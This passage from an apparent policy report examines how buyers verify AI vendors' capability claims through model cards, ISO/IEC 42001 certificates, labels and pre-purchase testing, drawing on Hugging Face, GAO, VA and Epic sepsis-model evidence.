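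Agencies told the researchers that they often fall back on outside certificates, such as SOC 2 for data security, as a rough sign that a vendor is well run, but not as a sign that its chatbot is accurate.

### Model cards and the download trial

The one experiment on whether documentation changes what people use comes from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Developers can attach a model card, a short document on how they trained and tested the model and what its limits are. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) covers the site as of October 2022, so its results are dated. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 (about 43%) had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

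Software detected which sections each card contained. About 74% of cards described training, but only 17.4% covered limitations and 15.4% covered evaluation. Even among the 100 most downloaded models, fewer than half of the cards had an evaluation section. The software found scores in only about 27% of evaluation sections, or roughly 4% of all cards.

Developers on Hugging Face disclosed much more about training than the vendors in the FactSheet study did, which makes sense because they were mostly giving their models away to people who wanted to build on them. But both groups disclosed little about test results, even though the developers had no public-records law to worry about. This is another reason to doubt that confidentiality explains most of the missing performance information.

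*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) gives a better picture of more recent cards. More than 90% of the 100 Hugging Face cards it covers included evaluation metrics. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 15%, because the paper used a small, deliberately varied sample and graded the cards differently. Only about a fifth of the cards had anything on interpretability, meaning how the model reaches its outputs.

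For the experiment, Liang and colleagues picked 42 fairly popular models that had no card or a card of 100 words or fewer. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each. This took about 40 minutes per model, and the cards averaged almost 600 words. They uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 in the next, and compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. The control group was 92 similar models that got no new card.

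They estimated the effect with a method called difference-in-differences:

$$Y_{i,t} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T_i + \beta_2 P_t + \beta_3 T_i P_t$$

Here $Y_{i,t}$ is a model's weekly downloads relative to its own average before the change, $T_i$ is 1 for models that got a card, and $P_t$ is 1 for the period after the change. The term $\beta_2$ measures changes shared by all the models, such as a general rise in traffic, and $\beta_3$ measures the extra change among models that got a card.

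The new cards made no visible difference in the first batch, where downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and by 2.4% for the others. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% for models with new cards (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change.

Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, because fewer people were choosing models that week. But the holiday, on 24 November 2022, fell within three weeks of both uploads, so it can't easily explain why the batches differ. With only 16 models in the second batch, the difference could reasonably be due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that the sample was small and call for larger randomised trials. None seems to have followed, and later research has mostly looked at what the documents contain.

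A download is also very different from a purchase, because it costs nothing, needs nobody's approval, and may come from an automated script. More importantly for a city, the trial tested whether having a card attracts users, and a well-written card can do that just as a good brochure can. The trial did not vary what the cards disclosed, so it can't show whether people avoid a model when its card reports a bad result. A city's buyers would need to respond that way for FactSheets to change which products it buys.

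## Certificates and labels, and whether buyers act on them

Staff at public agencies already treat outside certificates as a rough sign that a vendor is well run. A certificate for AI management now exists, based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. Microsoft now accepts this certificate as proof from its AI suppliers. Researchers have tested how people respond to certificates, labels and news of regulation, but none of their experiments followed a real purchase.

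### How a company gets the certificate

Suppose the company that sells the housing chatbot wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It starts by writing a scope statement, which sets out the parts of the business the certificate will cover. The scope could be the whole company or only the team that builds the chatbot. The auditor won't examine anything outside that scope.

The company then assesses the risks of its AI systems and, separately, how they could affect people and society. It chooses controls to address what it finds. These are practices such as keeping records of training data or naming someone to handle complaints. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls. The company goes through the list and records which controls it uses, and why, in a "statement of applicability". It can leave a control out if it can justify doing so.

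Some of the controls concern the companies on either side of it:

- It must divide responsibilities clearly between itself, its suppliers, its customers and other partners.
- It needs a process to make sure that what it buys, such as access to a developer's model, fits its own approach to responsible AI.
- Its approach must take account of what customers expect and need.

A vendor could satisfy all three without getting test results from the model's developer or giving its own results to the city.

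After an internal audit and a review by its managers, the company hires a certification body. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, check that certification bodies are competent. Since 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has set requirements for certification bodies that audit AI management. A body can still sell certificates without accreditation, so a buyer should look for the accreditation body's name on the certificate.

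The audit has two stages. The auditor first reads the company's documents to see whether it is ready, then holds interviews and samples records to check whether staff do what the documents describe. The company has to correct any major failure before it gets the certificate, but it only needs a plan to correct a minor one.

The certificate lasts three years. The auditor returns at least once a year for a surveillance visit, which is shorter than the original audit and covers only part of the system. A full reassessment is due before the certificate expires, and the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate in the meantime.

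### What a buyer learns about one chatbot

Under the control closest to the claim of "90% response accuracy", the company documents how it will test its AI systems and what criteria it will use. Suppose the test plan calls for 50 questions and a pass mark of 70%. A chatbot that gets 36 right passes with 72%, and the auditor has no reason to object if the company followed its plan and can explain it. A company that set its pass mark at 95% and released a much better chatbot, scoring 92%, without explaining why it missed the mark would be in more trouble with the auditor.

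ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certification bodies, bars certified companies from putting the certification mark on a product or using it in any way that suggests the product itself conforms. A company that advertises an "ISO 42001 certified chatbot" is therefore probably misusing its certificate.

The certificate also covers only one company in the chain. If the chatbot runs on another developer's model, the vendor's certificate isn't evidence that the developer manages its AI well, and the developer's certificate is no more useful for judging the vendor's product, although vendors may be tempted to mention it.

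A certificate is better evidence about what happens after the sale. A test result goes out of date when the vendor changes the model, but a company that follows the standard should retest after changes, record incidents and have someone responsible for acting on them. The certificate therefore gives a buyer some reason to think that test records exist. The buyer can ask for those records and the statement of applicability, and check that the certificate's scope includes the chatbot.

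### Microsoft's condition for AI suppliers

Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) requires every supplier of AI systems to provide independent assurance. A supplier can either submit an ISO 42001 certificate or pay an assessor to confirm that it meets Section K, the AI section of Microsoft's data protection requirements. The rule covers suppliers that build AI and those that configure, host or run somebody else's. According to Microsoft's website, the wider programme also covers suppliers that use AI in their work for the company.

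Microsoft is less strict about some other risks. A supplier that handles ordinary confidential data on its own premises can often declare its own compliance. For card payments, Microsoft follows the card industry's rules, which typically require an outside assessor for the largest processors and accept a self-assessment from smaller ones. The AI rule has no such exception for small suppliers.

Microsoft's purchasing software checks that a supplier's status is "Green" before a deal can go ahead. If a supplier misses the 90-day deadline for its yearly declaration, its status turns "Red" and it can't receive new orders covered by the programme.

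The assessors check little that relates to capability. Microsoft's *SSPA Independent Assessment Report Template* (2026) lists 13 requirements under Section K, including contract terms, prohibited practices, incident reporting, risk assessment and monitoring. None has accuracy or testing in its title, though "Systems Health" and "Failure of Intended Use" could touch on performance. The assessor must "validate the accuracy of the supplier's self-attestation". The form has no entry for "non-compliant" because the supplier has to fix every problem before submitting it. Microsoft can still ask the assessor for the test records.

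Microsoft requires a supplier of online software to have a security certificate (ISO 27001) that covers the service in its contract, and tells suppliers not to send one for a data centre instead. The guide has no such condition for the AI certificate (ISO 42001), so a supplier could meet the AI rule with a certificate for a different product unless Microsoft's reviewers object.

Even so, this is a private buyer refusing to place an order without outside proof, which goes further than asking for a document and filing it. Microsoft doesn't publish how many AI suppliers it has blocked. Many suppliers would probably get the certificate because they want the business, which would change their paperwork and perhaps their management, but Microsoft might end up buying the same product. A small city that made the same demand could lose bidders, because one small contract may not cover the money and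 staff time a start-up would spend on a certificate.

### Software buyers and two kinds of certificate

The experiment closest to a company's purchasing decision concerns open-source software, which anyone can use on the conditions in its licence. A company that breaks those conditions can face a lawsuit, so its software suppliers' compliance matters to it. The standard for licence compliance, ISO 5230, covers a supplier's processes, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. A supplier can certify itself through a free online questionnaire or hire an outside certifier.

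Wissel (2024), in *Firm Compliance and Governance of Open Source Software Activities*, tested how much the difference matters to 105 people involved in buying software, most of them in Germany. In this conjoint experiment, each person saw 16 pairs of imaginary offers and chose one or neither from each pair. The offers varied in the supplier's experience, past work with the buyer, customer recommendations, total cost and certificate. Wissel used the choices to estimate how much people valued each feature.

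Compared with no certificate, a third-party certificate multiplied the odds that a buyer would choose an offer by about 3.6, and self-certification multiplied them by about 2.5. The odds are the chance that the buyer chooses the offer divided by the chance that the buyer doesn't. An offer with a 20% chance of being chosen without a certificate would have about a 38% chance with self-certification and about a 47% chance with a third-party certificate.

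The odds ratio for third-party certification over self-certification is therefore about 1.4. Wissel's abstract gives 2.5 for this comparison, but 2.5 is the odds ratio for self-certification over no certificate.

Self-certification had a much larger effect on buyers who knew the standard. It multiplied the odds by about 3.3 among those who had heard of ISO 5230 and by about 1.8 among those who had not. *Certification of Open Source Software Compliance* (2026), a journal article on what appears to be the same experiment, concludes that self-certification can be a viable substitute for third-party certification. That seems reasonable for buyers who understand what the questionnaire involves.

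The experiment applies only partly to AI. Both standards deal with how a company works, and the participants chose software for a living, but Wissel told them to treat the two offers as equal in technical fit, delivery time and contract terms. In an AI purchase, the buyer is usually least sure of technical fit, which is what a capability claim is about. The experiment therefore measured how much a certificate helps when the products are equally good, not whether buyers would prefer a certified chatbot to one that did better in their own tests.

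Self-certification is probably also less trustworthy for AI. Interviewees in another part of Wissel's thesis argued that customers would quickly expose a false claim about licences by asking for the details. An inflated accuracy figure is harder to expose, because a city would need to run its own test. Even for licences, one interviewee warned that a company could have a process "that misses things".

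The participants may also have been unusually favorable to certificates. Wissel recruited 29 of the 105 through mailing lists, including one from the OpenChain Project, which developed ISO 5230. Just over half of all participants knew the standard.

Two other results are relevant to small AI vendors. The odds of choosing a supplier with extensive experience and no certificate were about 3.8 times those of choosing a third-party certified supplier with no experience. A certificate therefore helped a newcomer but fell far short of making up for a missing track record. Participants also preferred a certified supplier with above-average costs to an uncertified one with below-average costs, by about 1.6 to 1. This result is harder to believe because they were not spending any money.

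### What labels do to the public's trust

Other experiments have tested labels on people who might use or be affected by an AI system. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, asked 302 Swiss adults to rate AI systems before and after learning that the systems had a label. Each participant rated one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis or hiring. The label was an existing Swiss one for digital services, with 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users.

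de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments with fictional systems, mostly a program that screens job applications. Different groups saw the system with or without a label for trustworthy AI. In the second experiment some saw a simple label and others a more detailed one listing seven principles.

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Rise in willingness or intention to use |
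|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues | 302 Swiss adults, representative by age and gender | The same people before and after hearing of the label | 8.4 points out of 100 for high stakes, 4.6 for low stakes |
| de Almeida and colleagues, first | 128 people recruited through social media and messages | Simple label or none | 1.10 on a seven-point scale |
| de Almeida and colleagues, second | 232 people recruited the same way | Simple label, detailed label or none | 2.21 for the simple label, 2.46 for the detailed one |
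| de Almeida and colleagues, third | 846 people, mostly in the UK, from a sample meant to be representative | Detailed label, or a statement that the system had none | 0.55 on a seven-point scale |

The detailed label's effect was more than four times as large in the second experiment as in the third. The third provides better evidence because its sample was larger and the researchers did not recruit it through their own contacts. A rise of 0.55 on a scale with six steps is about 9% of the scale, close to what Scharowski and colleagues found for high-stakes uses. Together, the two studies suggest a modest effect on the public.

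Scharowski and colleagues found that labels had a larger effect in high-stakes cases, while de Almeida and colleagues found no significant difference between high and low stakes. The Swiss study had no separate group without a label and asked participants the same questions again, so some of its effect may come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to see.

Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people, some of whom noticed that the label had no measure of accuracy. One wanted a criterion showing that an AI was right 99% of the time rather than 80%. Others worried that the lack of such a measure could lead to "blind trust". Only 55% of the survey participants thought the label dealt with their concerns, yet ratings rose on average, even for hiring and medical diagnosis. If buyers react the same way, a certificate about data protection could make a weak accuracy claim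 more persuasive.

De Almeida and colleagues report that people who had seen a labelled system also trusted unlabelled ones less. This could push vendors to get certified, which is good if the label reflects a careful check. But a vendor with an excellent product and no certificate would also lose trust.

Labels could influence procurement staff less than the people in these studies. Procurement staff usually have colleagues to consult, written criteria and the option of running a test, and they may have to defend their choice to an auditor. But unlike ordinary users, they also face the temptation to rely on a certificate because it gives them a convenient justification if a purchase goes wrong. These experiments can't show which influence is stronger.

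### Managers who read about regulation

Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, surveyed more than a thousand managers in the United States. They randomly showed some of the managers information about one of four kinds of rule:

- a general AI law along the lines of the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act
- rules from the agency for their industry, such as the Food and Drug Administration for health care
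- existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights
- a data privacy law like California's

The managers then rated the importance of several ethical issues and said how many business processes, from 0 to 10, they would adopt AI in over the next year. The average was about 3.4 processes.

All four messages made managers rate safety as more important and intend to use AI in fewer processes. According to Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?*, the researchers' own summary, this trade-off was stronger in smaller firms and did not appear in the automotive and transport sector. None of the messages made managers more concerned about job losses.

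The study's closest evidence of an effect on purchasing comes from an exercise in which the managers divided an imaginary AI budget. Those who had read about general, agency-specific or existing law gave two to three percentage points more to AI strategy, which had an average share of about 15%. The money came mainly from staff training and from buying AI packages, which also had a share of about 15%.

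Managers who buy less AI aren't necessarily choosing more carefully, since they may be putting off purchases from honest and dishonest vendors alike. The study didn't ask managers to choose between suppliers with different evidence behind their claims, so it can't show whether news of regulation makes them favour the better-tested product.

The survey is also old. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) had already reported it in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?* in September 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. In that version, they found that industry- and agency-specific rules had a smaller effect on adoption. Managers today face laws that are already in force, and many of their staff use AI every day, so the same messages might affect them less. The messages might also affect them more, since a manager in 2019 could assume that AI regulation was not their concern.

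### What buyers report checking

EDUCAUSE (2025), an association for information technology in higher education, polled its members over three days in May 2025 and received 270 responses. When buying AI, 86% of respondents said they review data security, 86% compliance with data laws, and 77% whether the supplier would train models on the institution's data. Algorithmic bias was named by 30%, the lowest share for any listed factor.

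These priorities suit certificates for security and data protection better than certificates for AI management, and they largely don't cover the supplier's capability claims. EDUCAUSE did not report whether buyers asked for ISO/IEC 42001, or whether anyone had turned down a product. It found that only 36% of institutions with a process for buying AI check a product again after the first purchase to see what has changed, so for the rest, a supplier's certificate might be the only sign that anyone is still checking.

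The figures are rough. EDUCAUSE reported that 49% of respondents' institutions considered AI in their purchasing, but it gave 44% for larger institutions and 27% for smaller ones. The overall figure can't be higher than both group figures if the groups cover everyone, so EDUCAUSE may have used different totals. The poll also did not link answers to institutions, so several respondents could work at the same university.

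EDUCAUSE also offers a questionnaire for suppliers, and the latest version has a section on AI. One respondent hoped it would help but said vendors had not started using it.

In Britain, techUK's *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026) draws on a half-day workshop in March 2026 with vendors, procurement staff, lawyers and risk managers. It reports that buyers rarely request model cards, mainly because most procurement staff don't yet know how to interpret them. This is a reason to expect buyers to use certificates, since a purchasing officer can check the name and expiry date on one without understanding a benchmark. Many professional buyers may also be more like the lay participants in the label experiments than their jobs suggest.

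Participants at the workshop showed interest in moving towards "product-level certification, as distinct from organisational accreditation". The wording is a little confusing, because accreditation usually means checking the certifiers, but the distinction is the right one for capability claims. A product certifier could test a named version of the chatbot on fixed tasks and publish the result. Someone would have to pay to renew the certificate whenever the vendor changed the model, which could be every few months.

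A product certificate does not necessarily cover accuracy. The Swiss label, for example, applies to individual digital services, but its criteria concern matters such as encryption and keeping the service running. A buyer interested in accuracy would need a product certificate that included a performance test by an outsider.

techUK represents technology companies, and a workshop attracts people who already think that buying AI is a problem. Its report is useful for learning what buyers find difficult, but it can't show how common the difficulties are.

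### Stated choices and signed orders

People often overstate in surveys what they would do, especially when the approved answer has no consequences for them. Few managers want to tell a researcher that they would ignore a safety label. Labels therefore probably affect real purchases less than they affected choices in the experiments. The conjoint result on cost looks like an example, since a real buyer who had to defend a higher price to a finance director might care less about the certificate.

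Experiments could understate the effect of certificates because they measure how a person weighs a certificate against other things, whereas a rule like Microsoft's excludes any supplier without the certificate or the assessment, however much a manager likes the product. If certificates change which suppliers get contracts, they will probably do so mainly through rules like this, and less by making individual buyers more trusting.

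Purchasing records could show whether buyers act on certificates and labels. Microsoft's software already records which suppliers are Red, so the company could compare the AI suppliers it used before and after it introduced the condition, and count the orders it blocked. It would also need to check whether the products it bought afterwards failed less often, because a supplier can pass the check without improving its chatbot. Public bodies that award points for ISO/IEC 42001 in tenders could recalculate the scores without those points to see whether a different bidder would have won.

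## Tests that buyers run before they commit

Certificates, fact sheets and system cards all leave buyers relying on somebody else's work, but buyers can also test a product themselves before signing a long contract. They can try it on their own data, compare several suppliers on the same tasks, or run a pilot with real users. These tests are more useful if buyers decide beforehand which results would make them reject the product.

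### Four ways to check a claim

In a trial on its own data, a buyer gives the product past cases for which the buyer knows the right answer. The city that wants a housing chatbot could take 200 questions that residents asked last year and have housing officers mark the chatbot's answers. At five minutes an answer, the marking would take about 17 hours, and somebody would also have to write the correct answers and remove personal details. The vendor shouldn't see the questions first, because it could tune the product to them. A trial on old questions can't show how people will behave once the product is live, since residents may phrase things differently to a machine and staff may ignore good advice.

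A bake-off gives several products the same tasks. It takes more marking time, and small suppliers may not be able to spare people to take part, but it is a better way to tell products apart than comparing the suppliers' own figures. Suppose chatbot A gets 180 of 200 questions right (90%) and chatbot B gets 168 (84%). If they had answered different sets of questions, two equally good products would show a gap that large about 7% of the time. Because they answered the same set, the buyer can look only at the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. If there are 28 of these and A got 20 of them right, equally good products would split them that unevenly only about 4% of the time.

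The winner of a bake-off may still be worse than what the buyer has now. A city can check for this by entering its current service, such as its phone line, in the bake-off.

A pilot puts the product into real use for a limited time. It can show whether staff act on the output, which the other tests can't. The buyer has to pay for training, security checks and connections to its other systems, even if the vendor waives the fee. Like any limited test, a pilot can also miss rare failures.

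In a poll of 182 hospital leaders by the market-research firm Black Book Research, 70% had seen at least one AI pilot fail because of weak endpoints (the results a pilot sets out to measure), a poor fit with staff's work, or gaps in the data (Advisory Board, 2025). The poll is weak evidence of how common such failures are, but a pilot with no clear measure of success could plausibly run for months without helping anyone decide.

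Buyers who use acceptance criteria write down the pass mark before they see any results, which takes little more than a few meetings. The number of questions still matters. If a city buying a chatbot requires 170 right answers out of 200, a chatbot with a true accuracy of 90% will almost always pass, and one with a true accuracy of 80% will pass about one time in 20. If the city asks only 50 questions and requires 43 right answers, the weaker chatbot will pass about one time in five. Acceptance criteria also won't catch a failure that nobody thought to test for.

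### What federal agencies did before buying

*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, is the most detailed public account of how buyers test AI before they commit to it. GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions: four each at the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, three at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), and two at the General Services Administration (GSA). The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved, as well as Department of Commerce officials about wider efforts.

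GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so they can't show how common any practice is across the government. The review also relies largely on officials' descriptions of their own purchases.

Some agencies acquired AI that vendors had included in other software. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot that GSA had not asked for. VA ordered medical software with AI in it from an existing government catalogue. Buying this way is quick, and GAO notes that agencies get upgrades sooner. But an agency that never wrote down what it needed from the AI has no standard to test it against, and GAO warns that the contract may also lack terms covering AI.

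*AI Procurement Checklists* (Zick, Kortz and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with officials in Canada, Brazil and Singapore, whose governments had adopted special checks for AI purchases. One official described an agency that didn't apply those checks to a welfare case-management system because the agency hadn't set out to buy AI. The system turned out to include an AI component that decided the order in which caseworkers saw claims.

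Pilots can also avoid review because they often cost too little to trigger full purchasing rules. Zick and colleagues describe a city that used a vendor's cameras and AI to study parking in a historically over-policed neighbourhood. The study covered one square, so it fell below the spending threshold. A small pilot can be a careful way to test a claim, but it can also let a buyer start using a product that nobody has reviewed.

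Other teams in GAO's sample did test first. Officials on Maven, a military programme that uses AI to find potential targets in images, tried out several vendors' products under small contracts before making larger commitments. GSA ran leading AI models through a set of reliability tests before awarding multi-year contracts for USAi, its chatbot platform for federal agencies. GSA keeps testing the models to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. GAO doesn't report whether any vendor lost a larger contract because of its results, so these cases don't show that testing changed a purchase.

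In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a memo, M-25-22, that encourages agencies to test products before awarding a contract. It also says that agencies running an independent evaluation should use data that the vendor can't access and that closely resembles the data in real use. A companion memo, M-25-21, covers testing of high-impact AI. All the contracts GAO reviewed were older than M-25-22, so they can't show whether it changed how agencies test.

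An agency can also lose the chance to require tests when it buys through an existing contract. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) did this to get an AI tool that helps communities write disaster plans, because a new contract would have taken too long. The existing terms didn't let them require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

### Why VA dropped SoKAT

One of the 13 acquisitions, a tool called SoKAT, ended because the product wasn't worth its price. SoKAT read veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts so that crisis responders could follow up. Its maker, a small company also named SoKat, had placed second overall in a 2021 VA competition that accepted 40 teams. In an April 2022 announcement republished by GovForum, the company said VA had given it a contract, without competing bids, to pilot the tool.

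VA retired SoKAT in January 2023, before it went into regular use. Officials told GAO that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost.

An AI framework is very unlikely to have prompted that decision. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in the same month that VA retired the tool, and OMB's two memos came more than two years later. GAO had issued an accountability framework for AI in June 2021, but its account of SoKAT doesn't mention VA using that or any other framework. The reason officials gave was not specific to AI and would apply equally to a new ambulance or a payroll system.

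Buyers can reject an AI product on cost without measuring its accuracy. The US Army turned down proposals for targeting software on a new combat vehicle because the licences would have cost around $300,000 per vehicle each year, or more than $500 million a year in total. VA's judgement was harder because it needed to know how much SoKAT added to what it already had. NIST now recommends a similar comparison in its framework, which advises organisations to consider alternatives to an AI system. So VA's ordinary cost control covered some of what a framework would recommend, at least if officials measured the gain properly.

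It is unclear whether they did. GAO gives no figure for the gain or the cost, and VA officials did not document what they had learned. The case also does not show that the supplier made a false claim, since SoKAT could have found the warning signs it was built to find and still have been poor value. No pilot could have disproved the "massive potential" that SoKat claimed in its announcement.

The missing record matters because VA kept buying tools for the same purpose. Government Executive (2025) counted four entries in VA's 2024 inventory of AI uses that focused wholly or largely on finding veterans at high risk of suicide. A team working on one of them could have used SoKAT's test questions, or at least learned what size of improvement VA had considered too small.

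GAO found that none of the four agencies systematically recorded lessons from AI purchases, including purchases they had ended, because their policies didn't require it. FEMA staff noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images had trouble telling different types of dwelling apart. They told the vendor but kept no record of it, and FEMA chose to keep using the vendor for another 12 months. Homeland Security officials said in February 2026 that FEMA had retired the tool, but the review doesn't include a reason.

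GAO recommended that all four agencies start collecting these lessons and submit them to a shared repository. All four agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendations as open. GAO learned VA's reason by asking, and outsiders will struggle to find refusals like SoKAT's until agencies keep such records.

### Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals offer better measurements because they can compare a prediction with what later happened to the patient. The best-known example is a tool from Epic Systems, the largest US supplier of electronic health records. The tool warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

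Epic released its sepsis model in 2018 and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't, so a coin flip scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, hundreds of US hospitals were using the model before anyone independent had evaluated it.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 2,500 of the patients had sepsis, and at the alert setting the researchers used, the model caught only a third of them. It also flagged about 6,100 patients who didn't have sepsis, so only 12% of its alerts were correct. Staff saw alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't easily have noticed how often the alerts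 were wrong.

Later tests agreed that the first version was weak. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined the published outside tests of several Epic tools:

| Epic tool | Epic's reported AUROC | Combined AUROC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
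| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The gap ranges from almost nothing to about 0.15, so a hospital can't correct a supplier's figure by subtracting a fixed amount. Some of the gap may come from the tests, since a few covered unusual groups such as cancer patients. Results for the sepsis model also varied between hospitals, from 0.54 to 0.72 within a single study, so a good result at one hospital is weak evidence that the model will do well at another.

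This doesn't mean that Epic made up its numbers. Patel and colleagues note that Epic trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals, and scores often fall when a model is used on different patients. The first sepsis model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by relying on their suspicions.

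Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022, which it can train on each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with Epic's own range of 0.83 to 0.86. The hospitals kept the old version running without showing its scores to staff, and it did worse at every site. A buyer can test a new tool the same way, without any risk that a wrong alert will affect a patient.

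Even the better version produced many false alarms. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The alert threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss cases or give its staff too many alerts.

The score also depends on what the test counts. The new version scored at least 0.82 everywhere when the test counted whole hospital visits. When the test checked whether sepsis followed each prediction within four hours, the new version scored 0.75 to 0.86, and staff would have to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one real case. A supplier could truthfully quote the whole-visit scores to a hospital that cares more about the per-prediction results.

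The outside tests probably had some effect on the product. The second version dealt with several of the problems that researchers had criticised, though Epic might have revised the model anyway. Buyers seem to have responded more slowly. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan test, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. A hospital that moves to the second version also stays with the same supplier, and one that wanted a rival's tool would usually still have to connect it to Epic's record system.

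### How many hospitals test

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues work for the US federal office that oversees health IT, which funds an annual survey of hospitals by the American Hospital Association. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report how many hospitals with predictive tools had evaluated them on data from their own hospital or health system:

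| What hospitals evaluated | At least a few tools, 2023 | At least a few tools, 2024 | All or most tools, 2023 | All or most tools, 2024 | Answered "don't know", 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% | 63% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 73% | 74% | 44% | 57% | 21% |
| Results after rollout | Not asked | 79% | Not asked | 58% | 18% |

The share of hospitals that do any testing barely changed, but those that test have become more thorough. Press reports of the 2023 survey gave lower figures, such as the 61% for accuracy testing and 44% for bias testing in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Those figures appear to count only hospitals that tested all or most of their tools, so comparing them with the 82% and 74% for 2024 would greatly exaggerate the improvement.

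These numbers overstate how much testing happens before a purchase. Respondents reported what share of their hospital's models "have been evaluated", but not when, by whom or with what result. A hospital could have installed Epic's first sepsis model in 2019, tested it in 2023, found it weak and kept using it, and it would still count towards the 82%. The respondent is usually the chief information officer, who has some reason to give a reassuring answer. About half of hospitals didn't respond, although the researchers weighted the results to adjust for that.

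The "don't know" answers may be the most revealing, because the survey went to the person who knew most about each hospital's IT, and 15% of these respondents couldn't say whether anyone had checked the tools' accuracy.

The published results from the survey's newer edition cover adoption but not testing. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 81% of hospitals used AI in 2025 and 77% used generative AI, more than double the rate a year earlier. The most common use was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Testing this software is laborious because no single later event shows whether a note was right, so somebody has to compare the note with the recording. High testing rates for predictive tools in 2024 are therefore weak evidence that hospitals test the tools they have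 bought most quickly since.

### The people who can read the results

Testing depends on having staff who can do it. In 2024, 76% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system reported accuracy testing, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. This breakdown also seems to count only hospitals that tested all or most of their tools. The Black Book poll found that large health systems put a median of 6.8% of their 2026 IT quality or safety budgets into AI governance and safety, compared with 2.3% at small hospitals. Small hospitals may therefore be the least able to check suppliers' figures and have to rely on them most.

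Federal agencies have the same difficulty despite their size. Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed said limited access to experts, such as data scientists, made buying AI harder. A VA team buying software to help process benefit claims struggled to write good criteria for choosing between vendors. A shortage of data scientists and security experts delayed a purchase at Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency.

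Zick and colleagues had found much the same abroad two years earlier, when they studied two checklists for public buyers, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box*. They concluded that a checklist helps an expert remember everything but doesn't let a layperson do an expert's job.

One example is a system that predicts whether people will reoffend. It could be equally accurate for Black and white defendants, yet its errors could overstate the risk for Black defendants and understate it for white defendants. A purchasing officer who saw equal accuracy might conclude that the system had passed the bias check, while an expert would ask which kind of error it made for each group.

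They also asked a Harvard research group to find ways for a vendor to follow the World Economic Forum's guidelines to the letter while defeating their purpose. Among the several ways the group found, a vendor could say that its model was too complex to explain, when a simpler model might work just as well. It could also list the age, gender and race of the patients in its training data for a vaccine-priority tool, but leave out how many had weak immune systems. An officer without technical training would probably accept both answers.

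The officials said that hiring experts was only part of the solution. Some of the governments had units with the right skills, but it was difficult to get other agencies to ask them for help. The units tried to be approachable and encouraged buyers to come to them early. This was manageable when governments bought only a few AI systems a year, but Zick and colleagues doubted it would work at a larger scale. US federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024.

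The most advanced of these units sometimes built evaluation tools that many agencies could use. Shared tools would suit small buyers better than telling each one to hire a data scientist, and GSA's central testing of chatbot models is a step towards this. But a shared test has the same limit as a published benchmark, so each agency would still need a few hundred of its own questions and someone qualified to mark the answers.

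## Contract terms that bind a supplier to its claims

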